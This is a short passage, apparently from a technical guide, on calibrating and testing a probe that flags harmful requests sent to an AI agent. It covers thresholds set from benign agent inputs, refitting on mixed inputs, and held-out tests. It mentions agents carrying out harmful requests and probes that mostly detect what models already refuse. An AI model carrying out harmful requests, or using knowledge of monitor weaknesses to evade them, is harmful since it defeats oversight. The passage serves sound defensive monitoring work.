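Finally, a probe needs a new threshold for mixed inputs. The builder can collect harmless examples from the agent's normal work, including its schemas, emails and web pages, and set the threshold above 99% of their scores. With 1,000 examples, only about ten score above that threshold, so it will be imprecise. Separate thresholds for short and long inputs require more data. If the probe still misses many harmful requests, refitting it on mixed inputs may recover a signal that has moved. The final test should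 use tools and documents absent from the refitting data and include harmful requests that the agent carried out. Karne's results with single requests suggest that, without such requests in the test, a probe can score well by detecting mostly what the model already refuses.
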